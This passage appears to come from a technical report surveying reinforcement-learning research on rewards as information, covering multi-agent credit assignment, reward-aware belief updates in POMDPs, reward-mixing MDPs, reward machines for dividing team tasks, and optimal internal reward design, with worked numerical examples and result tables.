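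Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, with ten training runs each. They included COMA, QMIX (which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team), MAPPO (which limits how far each update can change the policy) and plain policy gradients, which make actions more likely when high returns follow them. Agents trained with each of the nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Under QMIX and three other methods, the agents stopped dropping the key altogether. Under MAPPO, they learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key afterwards.

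Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help. Malenfant and Richards then gave each agent its own last action as an extra input. Because all the agents' networks had memory, they could now track whether they had dropped the key. The plain policy-gradient agents learned to open both doors much more often than random agents did, although their success varied a lot. COMA, QMIX and MAPPO still failed. In a later test with policy-gradient agents, one past action was enough, and shuffling the order of the last eight actions reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

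In the standard definition, an agent's history already includes its own actions, so this change restored something the agents had been missing. It did not raise J*, because an agent with a fixed, non-random policy and a perfect memory can work out its past actions from what it has observed. During training, however, agents choose actions partly at random, so without a record they may not know what they did. The agents needed to know about their own gifts to learn from the reward, but they did not need to see their partner's.

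Malenfant and Richards also changed the rewards of the policy-gradient agents that received their last action. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door, which depends only on the agent's own behaviour, made them learn faster. A penalty for holding on to the key after opening the door made them avoid the key altogether. The agents seldom opened both doors without the individual rewards, and never learned to without the collective reward.

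To make learning more reliable, Malenfant and Richards split an agent's expected return into an individual part and a collective part, J_c. The collective part depends on the partner's policy, which changes as the partner learns. They add a correction term to each policy update, based on how J_c responds when both agents' policies change. The term is

∇ᵢ∇ⱼJ_c · Ψ

where ∇ᵢ and ∇ⱼ are derivatives with respect to the two agents' policy parameters, and Ψ is a scaling factor based on the probabilities in the partner's policy at the end of the episode. A simpler version, which they call self-correction, uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's. It therefore needs no information about the partner, but the agent must be able to tell individual rewards from collective ones.

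After 26,000 episodes, agents with and without self-correction had fairly high success rates, but those with it varied the least. They were also more stable than agents trained with LOLA, an earlier method in which each agent takes its partner's learning into account. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made the agents compete for the key. These experiments support the method better than its derivation does, because the derivation equates the average log-probability of an action with the policy's entropy, which has the opposite sign.

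### When a learner can exploit a fact in its reward

As in the two-door problem, a reward used only for training can teach a learner facts that stay true, but not facts specific to the current situation. A lasting fact helps only if it makes one of the learner's options better on average than another and the learner can connect the reward with what it did. How long learning takes depends on how much else affects the reward.

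Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how quickly a team can learn from a global reward alone. In their example, each of n agents has two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0, but the learning algorithm sees only the team's average. Each trial can produce only n + 1 different averages, so m trials can lead a deterministic algorithm to at most (n + 1)ᵐ policies. Because there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of correct actions, the number of trials needed in the worst case grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

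Bagnell and Ng suggest that 100,000 traffic lights might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience, though the bound works out at about 2,800 days. If the algorithm sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of agents, n. Difference rewards would also solve the problem in their example, because each agent would receive 1/n for the correct action and 0 for the other, and one trial would show which is correct.

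An agent can sometimes identify its own contribution to the team reward without a central party. In *All learning is local*, Chang, Ho and Kaelbling treat the global reward as the agent's own reward plus an unknown amount that drifts over time. The agent estimates both with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking changing quantities. They tested this with ten agents that did not affect each other's movements but each received the sum of all ten rewards. In a typical run, seven of the ten agents using the filter found the best policy and the other three came close.

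About half of the ordinary Q-learning agents also found the best policy at first. But when the others caught up, the global reward rose for reasons unrelated to the early learners' actions, and the early learners' performance dropped sharply. The filter prevents this by removing the other agents' contribution from the training signal. To respond to what the others are currently doing, an agent would instead have to receive that contribution in time for its next move and use it.

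## Agents that receive reward information while acting

An agent that receives a reward before its next move can use it as evidence about the hidden state. The standard belief update for a POMDP leaves the reward out. *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Izadi and Precup, 2005) argues that this wastes useful information and proposes an update that includes the reward.

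### Rewards in Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a, and then receives observation o and reward r. Its new probability for state s′ is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o) P(r | s, a, s′) / P(o, r | b, a)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all s′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Removing the factor P(r | s, a, s′) and using P(o | b, a) as the denominator gives the standard update. The factor can be multiplied in because the update assumes that the observation and the reward are independent given s, a and s′.

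In most benchmark problems, each transition has a fixed reward. The factor is then 1 for transitions with reward r and 0 for all others, so the agent rules out every transition with a different reward. If the agent could have worked out the reward from its action and observation, all the transitions it still considers possible have the same reward, and receiving it doesn't change the agent's belief.

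If the reward is noisy, it shifts the belief without settling it. Suppose a pallet blocks aisle 7 on 10% of days. A robot turns into the aisle, and a sensor that is right 80% of the time reads "clear". The robot's probability that the aisle is blocked falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or about 2.7%. The controller then charges the penalty for entering a blocked aisle. If it never makes mistakes, the probability jumps to 100%. If it charges the penalty on 90% of the days when the aisle is blocked and, by mistake, on 5% of the others, the probability becomes

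0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.05) = 1/3

If no penalty arrives, the probability falls to about 0.3%, so the absence of a penalty is evidence too.

### Planning with reward-based beliefs

Izadi tested the method on five standard problems in *On Knowledge Representation and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2007). In three of them (network, coffee and line4-2goals), rewards distinguish states that observations do not. In the 4 × 4 grid, rewards and observations carry the same information, and in the shuttle problem, rewards add information only for certain actions.

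While following the same random policy, agents in the first three problems were much less uncertain about the state if they used their rewards. In the other two, the rewards made no noticeable difference. Izadi then computed the best achievable values with an exact planner, with a limit of five hours for each run:

| Problem | Possible observations | Possible rewards | Best value without rewards in the belief | Best value with them |
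|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 | 6 | 293.2 | 340.2 |
| Line4-2goals | 1 | 2 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 2 | 2 | 1.209 | 1.209 |
| Coffee | 3 | 12 | Not solved in time | 0.00 |
| Shuttle | 5 | 3 | Not solved in time | Not solved in time |

The network result meets this report's strict standard. The best policy based on observations alone is worth 293.2 (J*), while an agent that also uses its rewards gets 340.2 on the same objective. These are the benchmark's ordinary rewards, which happen to depend on facts that the observations leave out. Nobody engineered them to carry a message, unlike the rewards in the small-bonus code for the two-door problem.

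In line4-2goals, by contrast, the rewards soon removed almost all uncertainty about the state but did not raise the best value. Knowing the state is useful only if it changes what the agent should do. Baisero and Amato later tested several policies on this problem, and a random policy scored as well as the optimal one.

Using rewards also changed how long planning took. An exact planner stores its solution as a set of vectors, each giving the value of one plan in every state. For the coffee problem with ten steps to go, including rewards in the belief cut the number of vectors from 263 to five and made planning about 450 times faster. In the network problem, rewards multiply the number of signals the agent might receive, and planning took 27% longer. Izadi concludes that there is no point in including rewards that don't reduce uncertainty, because they only add computation.

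An approximate planner gave similar results. Simulated returns rose from 241 to 353 in the network problem and from −1.92 to −0.97 in the coffee problem, and hardly changed in the grid and shuttle problems. However, in the shuttle problem with ten steps to go, the exact planner's best value fell from 11.97 to 11.24 when the belief included rewards. An agent can always ignore extra information, so at least one of these values must be wrong. In line4-2goals, the approximate planner's return fell from 1.24 to 0.48. Random actions do as well as any policy in that problem, so the drop probably comes from the simulations.

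### The dispute over observable rewards

Baisero and Amato object that rewards exist to rank behaviour and may be absent when the policy is in use. Their objection applies directly to this method, because an agent with a reward-based belief cannot update it if no reward arrives. They were criticising a similar practice in work on predictive state representations, which describe a system without using hidden states. These models store predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "move left, then see the loading bay", and its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

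These models predict observations correctly but can fail to predict rewards. Baisero and Amato give the example of an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up a load at one end when it has none, and 1 for dropping the load at the other end. It sees whether it is at either end or in between, but not whether it is loaded. There are ten states, because the agent can be in any of the five cells with or without a load. Being loaded never affects what the agent will see, so the predictive model merges each loaded state with the empty state in the same cell. The closest reward function that the merged model can represent gives 0.5 at either end regardless of the load, and the best plan under this function is to go to one end and stay there.

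Earlier researchers avoided this problem by making the reward part of the observation. Two states with different rewards then produce different observations, so the model can distinguish them. But this also lets the agent use its rewards to choose actions, which changes the task.

Baisero and Amato's alternative makes the model predict rewards without showing them to the agent. To each test q, they add a final action z, and the model stores

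r(qz | h) = P(q | h) × R(hq, z)

This is the probability that the test succeeds after history h, multiplied by the expected reward of taking action z afterwards. If z is a dummy action whose reward is always 1, the formula gives the ordinary test probability, so one set of numbers covers both observations and rewards. The agent updates these numbers using only its actions and observations.

Of 63 benchmark problems, eight had rewards that the ordinary predictive model could not represent. Baisero and Amato could solve six of these. In all six, their model led to policies as good as those from the original POMDP. The ordinary model led to worse policies in all but line4-2goals. In the corridor, policies from their model earned 4.5 and those from the ordinary model earned 0.6, while random actions earned 1.2.

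An agent in the corridor can also plan for a reward that it never sees. If it remembers which end it visited last, it knows whether it is loaded and therefore where the next reward is.

Both sides are correct, but they solve different problems. Izadi and Precup assume that the environment sends the agent its rewards, so ignoring them can hurt performance, as the network problem shows. Baisero and Amato keep to the POMDP as defined, where the policy depends only on actions and observations. A designer's choice between them depends on whether anyone will compute the reward and send it to the agent while it works. A warehouse controller that keeps sending penalties during operation satisfies Izadi and Precup's assumption. If the penalties exist only in a training simulator, a policy that relies on them will fail in the warehouse.

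### When only the rewards depend on the hidden fact

Rewards matter most when nothing else the agent receives depends on the hidden fact. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies this case. At the start of each episode, the environment picks one of M reward functions, called contexts, and uses it for all H steps. The agent sees the full state but not the context, and the states change in the same way in every context. One application is a website whose visitors move between pages in similar ways but want different things.

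Since the movements are the same in every context, their probabilities cancel out of Bayes' rule and only the reward factors remain. If context m has a starting probability of wₘ, its probability after t steps is proportional to

wₘ × Pₘ(r₁ | s₁, a₁) × ⋯ × Pₘ(r_t | s_t, a_t)

An agent that looks only at the current state cannot adapt to the context, because the state contains no information about it. To act optimally, the agent has to remember past rewards, or at least these M probabilities.

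For example, suppose an agent without a sensor opens one of two doors, twice in a row. In one context, the left door gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the right door with probability 0.1; otherwise the reward is 0. In the other context, the probabilities are reversed. The contexts are equally likely, so each door gives 0.5 on average, and an agent that ignores its rewards has an expected total of 1.0 whichever doors it opens. An agent that remembers its first reward can open the same door again after a 1 and switch after a 0. Its second door is then the better one with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the second step and 1.32 in total.

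To do this, the agent must already know how each context pays, which it has to learn over many episodes without ever being told which context it was in. Averaging the rewards for each door gives 0.5 for both and hides the difference. Kwon and colleagues use correlations between rewards in the same episode instead. An agent that opens the left door twice gets 1 both times in

½ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41

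of episodes. If the two rewards were unrelated, it would be 0.5² = 0.25. The excess of 0.16 is 0.4², so the door's probability of paying must lie 0.4 above its average in one context and 0.4 below it in the other, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. An agent that opens the left door and then the right gets 1 both times in only 9% of episodes. That is 0.16 less than 0.25, so the doors must be good in opposite contexts. The agent can't tell which context to call the first, but with equal probabilities the labels make no difference.

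The agent therefore uses rewards over many episodes to learn how each context gives rewards, which stays the same, and within an episode to identify which context it is in.

### How many episodes this takes

In larger problems, the agent may be unable to visit some pairs of situations in the same episode, so it can never measure their correlation. Kwon and colleagues show that it does not need to, because pairs that rarely occur together have little effect on the result. Their algorithm explores each pair roughly according to how easily the agent can reach it, finds a model that fits the measured correlations, and plans with that model.

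With S states, A actions and two equally likely contexts, this finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes that grows as S²A², multiplied by a polynomial in H and 1/ε. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, improved the dependence on ε and extended the result to any number of contexts. Leaving out factors that depend on neither S, A nor ε, except for logarithms, the bounds are:

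| Contexts | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that some problems require |
|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | S²A²/ε² | S²A²/ε² |
| M | (SA)ᵈ/ε², where d is the smaller of 2M − 1 and H | SA to a power that grows at least as fast as √M, divided by ε² |
| M, with rewards fixed once the context is known | SA to a power that grows as log M, divided by ε² | No separate bound given |

The exponent 2M − 1 appears because pairs of rewards are not enough to separate many contexts, so the agent needs correlations among as many as 2M − 1 rewards from one episode. With ten states and four actions, SA is 40, so the leading factor is 40² = 1,600 for two equally likely contexts and 40⁵, or about 100 million, for three contexts in episodes of at least five steps.

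The lower bound comes from a problem that works like a combination lock. At each step, one action is correct, and every other action gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The contexts are arranged so that the rewards for correct actions also look like fair coin flips unless the agent gets the whole sequence right in one episode. The agent therefore has to try a large share of all possible sequences to find a pattern in the rewards. A received reward can depend on a hidden fact and still be nearly useless until the agent has combined it with many other rewards.

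These results are about the number of episodes, not computing time. The 2021 algorithm runs in polynomial time for two equally likely contexts, but Kwon and colleagues leave open how to find a matching model efficiently for more contexts.

### Reward machines

In the cases so far, the agent receives a number and must work out what it means. In some systems, the agent also receives information about how far its task has progressed. A reward machine is a finite automaton that changes state when certain events occur and outputs a reward with each change. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a tuple (U, u_I, Σ, δ, σ), where U is a set of machine states, u_I is the starting state, and Σ is a set of events. The function δ(u, e) gives the next machine state when event e occurs in state u, and σ(u, u′) gives the reward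 for moving from u to u′. A separate labelling function detects the events from the state of the environment.

A reward machine is useful when the right action depends on what has already happened. A robot that must collect a parcel before delivering it should act differently in the same corridor at each stage. Q-learning with a reward machine keeps a table of values for each machine state, so the robot can learn a separate behaviour for each stage. After every step, the algorithm also uses the machine's rules to compute the reward that the same step would have earned at every other stage, and updates those tables too.

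The agent has to know which state the reward machine is in, which is harder if the event detectors make mistakes. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) has the agent keep a belief over machine states and averages the reward over the possible machine transitions, weighted by their probabilities.

### Dividing a team's task

Neary and colleagues use reward machines to split a team's task between agents that cannot see one another. In their main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal, but a red region blocks its path. A yellow region blocks agent 2 and a green region blocks agent 3. Pressing the button of the same colour opens each region, and the red button works only if two agents stand on it at once. The team has to go through these steps:

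1. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 through.
2. Agent 2 presses the green button, which lets agent 3 through.
3. Agents 2 and 3 stand on the red button together.
4. Agent 1 crosses the red region and reaches the goal.

The team's machine has eight states and outputs a reward of 1 when agent 1 reaches the goal. Every other transition pays 0.

The designer then gives each agent a list of the events that matter to it. Agent 1's list covers the yellow button, the red button and the goal. Agent 2's covers the yellow, green and red buttons and its own arrivals at and departures from the red button. Agent 3's covers the green and red buttons and its own arrivals at and departures from the red button.

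The method builds an agent's local machine from the team's machine by merging any two states connected by an event that is not on the agent's list. It then merges more states where necessary, so that each event leads from a given state to only one next state. For agent 1, all the states between the yellow and red button presses merge into one. This leaves four states, in which agent 1 has to, in turn, press the yellow button, wait for the red button, go to the goal, and stop.

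If two or more agents have the same event on their lists, their machines must move together when it occurs, so the agents have to communicate. An agent's detector reports a shared event whenever what the agent sees is consistent with the event happening. The agent then checks with every teammate that has the event on its list, and its machine moves only if all their detectors report it too. Agent 1 can therefore learn that the red button is down without seeing the button or the agents on it. It can also infer that agent 2 must have pressed the green button earlier, although that button isn't on agent 1's own list.

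### When the parts add up to the whole

Splitting a task like this can go wrong. If the yellow button were not on agent 1's list, agent 1's machine would no longer require agent 1 to press it, and agent 2 would never get through. Neary and colleagues prove that one condition rules out such failures. The local machines, running in parallel and taking shared events together, must form a combined machine that is bisimilar to the team's machine, which means that each of the two can match every sequence of transitions and rewards that the other can make. A sequence of events then completes the team's task exactly when it completes every agent's local task.

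A program can check the condition before training. If the condition fails, Neary and colleagues suggest that the designer add events to the agents' lists, which gives the agents more information without changing the reward.

The condition also limits the team's chance of success. If Vᵢ is the probability that agent i's local task gets completed and there are N agents, the team's probability V satisfies

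max(0, V₁ + ⋯ + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N)

If three agents each succeed in 95% of episodes, for example, the team succeeds in 85% to 95% of them, depending on how often the agents fail in the same episodes.

Each agent can therefore train alone, and the agents are put together only when the team is tested. When an agent's detector signals a shared event during training, the training program confirms the event with a probability of 0.3 at each step, to simulate teammates who eventually do their part.

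Neary and colleagues tested separate training on 10 × 10 grids, with ten runs for each task. When two agents had to meet before going to different goals, separate training was more than ten times faster than training one central controller, but slightly slower than a hierarchical method in which each agent learns on its own. When ten agents had to meet, only separate training succeeded among the methods that could be run. In the button task, separate training found a solution 20 steps shorter than the hierarchical method's.

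These comparisons do not measure the value of knowing the machine's state, because the competing agents had similar knowledge. In the button task, for instance, those agents received a record of which buttons the team had pressed. Neary and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to separate training, which gives each agent more frequent rewards and avoids having teammates that change as they learn.

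### Where the knowledge about teammates comes from

Agent 1's reward is 0 at every step until it reaches the goal. While it waits, the reward indicates only that the task is unfinished, which the agent already knows. It finds out that the red button is down from the change in its machine's state, which depends on the confirmation from its teammates. A trained agent could work without receiving any rewards, as long as its machine kept running. If the confirmations stopped, its machine would stay in the waiting state even after its teammates had pressed the button.

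For example, a warehouse robot can drive to a gate or take a detour. Its partner, which it cannot see, opens the gate in time on half of all days. Driving to the gate earns 10 if it is open and 0 if it is shut, and the detour always earns 6. Without a signal, the robot should take the detour, because the gate is worth only 5 on average. If the robot can observe its machine's state, which changes when the gate opens, it can choose the gate when it is open and the detour otherwise, earning 8 on average. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so the extra 2 comes from the added observation.

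A payment of 0.01 when the gate opens would also work if the robot received it before choosing, like the small bonus in the two-door problem, but so would a message without a payment.

### Tasks that fail the strict condition

The bisimilarity condition applies to every conceivable sequence of events, including ones that could never happen. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2025) shows that the condition therefore rules out some tasks that agents can divide between them.

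In the paper's example, two agents have to start a generator during a flood. Agent 1 must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door. Agent 2 waits for the door to open and then starts the generator. The team fails if agent 2 starts the generator before agent 1 has closed the pipe, but agent 2 learns only when the door opens, not whether the pipe is closed. Agent 1 might unlock the door and close the pipe only after agent 2 has started the generator. This sequence is a success under both local machines but a failure under the team's machine, so the task does not meet the strict condition.

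But this sequence cannot happen. The way from the pipe to the door includes a one-way ramp, so agent 1 can't go back to the pipe after unlocking the door. Corazza and colleagues let an expert write down such facts, which they then turn into another automaton that rejects impossible sequences. The relaxed condition joins this automaton to both the team's machine and the combined local machines before comparing them. They prove that the earlier guarantees still hold for every sequence that can occur, provided the expert's facts are true. They also prove that any task that met the strict condition meets the relaxed one.

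The ramp, a lasting feature of the building, lets agent 2 learn about the pipe from a signal about the door. If agent 1 does its job, the pipe must be closed by the time the door opens, so agent 2 can then safely start the generator.

The same facts can shorten training. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, it can no longer earn a reward, so the training program ends the episode early. Over 50 runs, training the agents separately with these facts took about a tenth as many steps as training a central controller. The facts also helped the central controller.

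In another of their tasks, a laboratory has had either a fire or a radiation leak, with equal probability, and the agents must go to the right tool for the accident. Agent 1 can sense only heat and agent 2 can sense only radiation. Since exactly one accident has happened, an agent that detects nothing on entering can infer that the accident was the one it cannot sense.

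## Rewards designed for agents with limited perception or planning

Agents often fail to use information they already have because they plan only a few steps ahead or forget what they have seen. A designer who cannot remove such a limit can sometimes compensate for it by giving the agent a different reward. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win. A reward for winning comes only at the end of the game, which may be further ahead than the program can plan. A reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives it a nearer goal.

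### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat the choice of reward as a search. Let G(R) be the behaviour that an agent G ends up with when it pursues the reward R. The designer looks for

R* = arg max J(G(R)), over all R in 𝓡

where J is the designer's objective and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer is willing to try. One search sits inside another. In the inner search, the agent plans or learns to collect as much of R as it can. In the outer search, the designer compares the resulting behaviours by their scores on J. The engineered reward R is called the agent's internal reward.

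The inner search does not have to succeed, because G(R) is what the agent actually does, including its mistakes. The best reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. Singh and colleagues were thinking of evolution, so their objective is an animal's reproductive fitness, averaged over the environments it might be born into.

If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward R₀, and the agent can compute every reward in 𝓡 from its own history, then

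J(G(R₀)) ≤ J(G(R*)) ≤ J*

The first inequality holds because the search can always return R₀, and the second because no reward of this kind can make an agent outperform the best policy its observations allow. An unbounded agent can follow any rule that maps histories to actions, and it always finds the best one for its reward. It already reaches J* with R₀, so no other reward can improve its score. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) presents this as a conjecture, but it follows from the definitions, as Sorg's thesis argues. A bounded agent may score less than J* with R₀, and a different reward can then narrow the gap.

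### A worm the agent cannot see

Sorg and colleagues ran five experiments, each with a different limit on the agent. In one, the agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors, joined only at their left ends. A worm lies at the right end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right end of one of the other two. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten per step.

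The agent observes its own location, whether it has just eaten, and whether there is a worm in its cell. It learns a model by counting how often each action led from one observation to another, and uses the model to plan as far ahead as necessary. But it treats its latest observation as the full state, so its plans don't depend on which corridors it has already checked.

The designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The internal rewards have the form

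R = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action after the same observation. If β₂ is positive, the second term rewards the agent for doing things it has not done recently. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights by running agents in the environment, and then measured the scores over 200,000 steps in each of 200 trials.

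| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward found (β₁ = 0.147, β₂ = 0.989) | 0.0745 |
| Agent that remembers which corridors it has checked | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward, the agent ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than an agent acting at random. Its model kept predicting worms where it had eaten before, so it got stuck checking the same place. The internal reward included a bonus for going elsewhere, which outweighed the false predictions without correcting the model.

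The last score in the table is J*, which can also be calculated by hand. An agent that remembers where it has been does best by checking the nearest unchecked corridor first, which takes 8⅔ steps per worm on average, or 0.1154 worms per step. If it could see the worm, it would need only 6⅓ steps and score 0.158. With the best internal reward, the agent scored about 65% of J*, but no reward computed from the agent's history could have raised its score from 0.115 to 0.158.

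In another experiment, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. With a limit of zero, it acted at random regardless of its reward. With a limit of eight or more, it acted optimally on the designer's reward, and the internal reward added nothing. At limits in between, the internal reward helped, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

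### A reward that works as a memory

The recency bonus depends on what the agent did earlier, which its latest observation does not include. Comparing the agent with one that follows a fixed policy based only on the latest observation can measure the effect of this. In the middle and left-hand cells of a corridor, the fixed-policy agent cannot tell whether it is on its way in or out, so it has to turn at random.

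Suppose the agent heads inwards with probability a from the left-hand cell and p from the middle cell. For the top or bottom corridor, getting out takes 1 + 2/((1 − a)(1 − p)) steps on average and getting in takes at least 2/(ap). The total is at least 17, with the minimum at a = p = ½. For the middle corridor, the total is at least 8. For each worm, the agent has to leave one corridor, enter another and eat. Each corridor comes up equally often, so a worm takes at least (17 + 17 + 8)/3 + 1 = 15 steps on average, and the score cannot exceed 1/15, or about 0.067.

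The agent with the internal reward scored 0.0745, more than any such policy can. Singh and colleagues measured about 0.041 with the same weights over a lifetime of only 10,000 steps, including the time spent learning the model. The internal reward let the agent use its own past, which its planner would not otherwise have used. This enlarged the set of policies the agent could follow, much as a received bonus does in the two-door problem, but here the added information came from the agent's own history. A record of the corridors it had checked would have worked better, with a score of 0.1153.

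### A dark room and a fan

In the Dark Room experiment, the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners of a grid, and the agent always sees where the worm is. The shortest route between the corners goes through a dark room of two cells that the agent cannot tell apart. One move in ten fails and takes the agent in a random direction. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the side it had entered from, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side.

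The internal rewards again included a term for eating. A second term measured how badly the agent's model had recently predicted each kind of move, and a third rewarded actions the agent had seldom tried. The best weights for the three terms were 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047, respectively. These weights penalised the agent for going where its model was unreliable but gave it a small incentive to explore, without which it might never have built a good model.

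In the Windy experiment, which used the same agent and reward terms, a fan blows the agent away from the worm whenever it enters a certain cell. The agent sees both its own location and the worm's, but its model assumes that the worm's location does not affect its movements.

| Reward | Dark Room, worms per step | Windy, worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
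| Best internal reward found | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best route that avoids the difficult cells | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In both environments, the best internal reward made the agent take the long way round. The agent can do this using only its current location and the worm's, so the reward mainly steered it to a policy it could already represent. The penalty did not help it work out which half of the dark room it was in. Sorg did not test an agent that kept track of this, but such an agent could probably walk straight through, so J* in the Dark Room may be higher than 0.0903.

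The last experiment used Acrobot, a standard problem in which the agent swings a two-jointed arm until its tip is high enough. The agent observes the joints' angles and speeds, but its Q-learning algorithm stores values only for coarse ranges of them. Adding the tip's height to the reward helped at every resolution except the coarsest.

### Where the internal rewards got their facts

The agent can compute each of these rewards from its observations, its actions or the errors of its own model. None of the rewards uses the location of a hidden worm. The planning agents evaluate their reward function every time they choose an action, so if the function had depended on the worm's true location, they could have used it to find the worm.

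The weights, by contrast, can contain lasting facts that no single agent has yet had the chance to learn, because the designer finds them by running many agents in the environment. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes. For the first 10,000 steps, the boxes are empty. After that, every closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it immediately after opening the box. The best of the 54,000 rewards they tried gave a hungry agent −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent practised opening boxes long before there was anything in them. Nothing it had observed by then suggested that food would come, but the researchers had tested each reward on whole lifetimes.

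Sorg gives an example in which the reward is suited to the length of the agent's run, although the agent does not observe how much time is left. A Q-learning agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them to a pond and eat fish, worth 1 each. It takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For runs of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward penalised eating fish, because the agent would have had too little time to benefit from learning how. For runs of 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward encouraged eating fish and penalised eating worms.

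As with the prize that is always behind the left door, lasting facts like these do not raise J*.

### Why shaping is not enough

Potential-based shaping would not have stopped the agent that couldn't see the worm from getting stuck. If the potential depends only on situations that the planner distinguishes, the bonuses cancel in the planner's model, so the agent makes the same plan and gets stuck in the same place. Singh and colleagues conclude that shaping cannot change behaviour permanently. This is too strong when the potential depends on a hidden state. Such a potential permanently changed the choice of the robot that could not tell its two unloading bays apart.

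A potential can also depend on the agent's whole history. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, interpret added rewards as corrections for a learner that misjudges the value of its situation or of the information it has gathered. They prove that potentials over histories never change which learning algorithms are optimal. Their proof assumes that the learner knows the formula for the added reward from the start, so it gets no information from observing that reward.

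The idea was tested on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. A bonus for distance from the valley floor led the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential prevented this but did not speed up learning. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training did speed it up, because the agent no longer lost the bonus when the car rolled back.

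### Counting the cost of the search

Time spent searching for a good internal reward might be better spent planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish weak from strong mitigation. An internal reward R* weakly mitigates an agent's limits if the agent scores higher with it than with the designer's reward R₀, or J(G(R*)) > J(G(R₀)), however long R* took to find. Strong mitigation requires that, with the same limit on computing time, an agent that spends some of its time searching for a better reward outscores the best agent that spends all of it planning with R₀.

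To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues built agents in two parts. An actor plans with whatever internal reward it currently has, while a critic adjusts that reward to improve the score on the designer's objective. They compared these nested agents with ordinary planners at many settings of planning depth and, for some planners, number of simulated runs. When the planners started with a fixed model of the environment, the nested agents were better below a certain computing time per decision:

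| Task | Nested agent better below |
|---|---|
| Small foraging grid | 0.22 milliseconds |
| Larger foraging grid | 8 milliseconds |
| Grid with dark rooms, incorrect model | 2 milliseconds |
| Taxi that collects and delivers passengers | 4 milliseconds |

On the small grid, an ordinary planner that looked 11 steps ahead acted optimally, so the time spent on the reward was wasted. When the agents had to learn their models, the nested agents performed best at every setting tested on the larger foraging grid and the grid with dark rooms, but the nested agent that had done well in the taxi task no longer did well there.

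Bratman and colleagues also ran tests on the board game Othello, with 30,000 games per trial. At the most demanding setting, the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move as an ordinary planner with the same depth and number of simulated games. It still played better than ordinary planners given the same time.

The critic has to receive the designer's reward while the agent is acting, so the reward could in principle give the agent new information. In these tasks, however, the reward was for events the agent could observe anyway, such as eating, delivering a passenger or winning a game.

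### Internal rewards for teams

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, extend the problem to teams. The designer looks for a set of internal rewards, one for each agent, that maximises the team's score. The agents have separate observations and cannot communicate. Each has a correct model of the environment but has to predict its partner's actions from past behaviour, and the partner's behaviour depends on the partner's own internal reward.

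In two tasks with two agents each, teams that learned individual internal rewards outscored teams in which both agents pursued the team reward, even after accounting for the extra computation. Learning stayed stable although both rewards were changing at once. Individual rewards also helped the agents specialise in different roles. The hand-written plan did the same on the crowded beach, but these agents learned how to divide the roles from experience with the team's score.

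### Learned internal rewards

Later work has extended the approach to other kinds of agents. Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, reuse internal rewards from earlier tasks when an agent faces a new one. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, develop a way to learn internal rewards for agents that learn a policy rather than plan. Bahrpeyma notes that no theorem guarantees that such learned rewards preserve the best policy. This may not matter for a bounded agent, which could not find that policy anyway.

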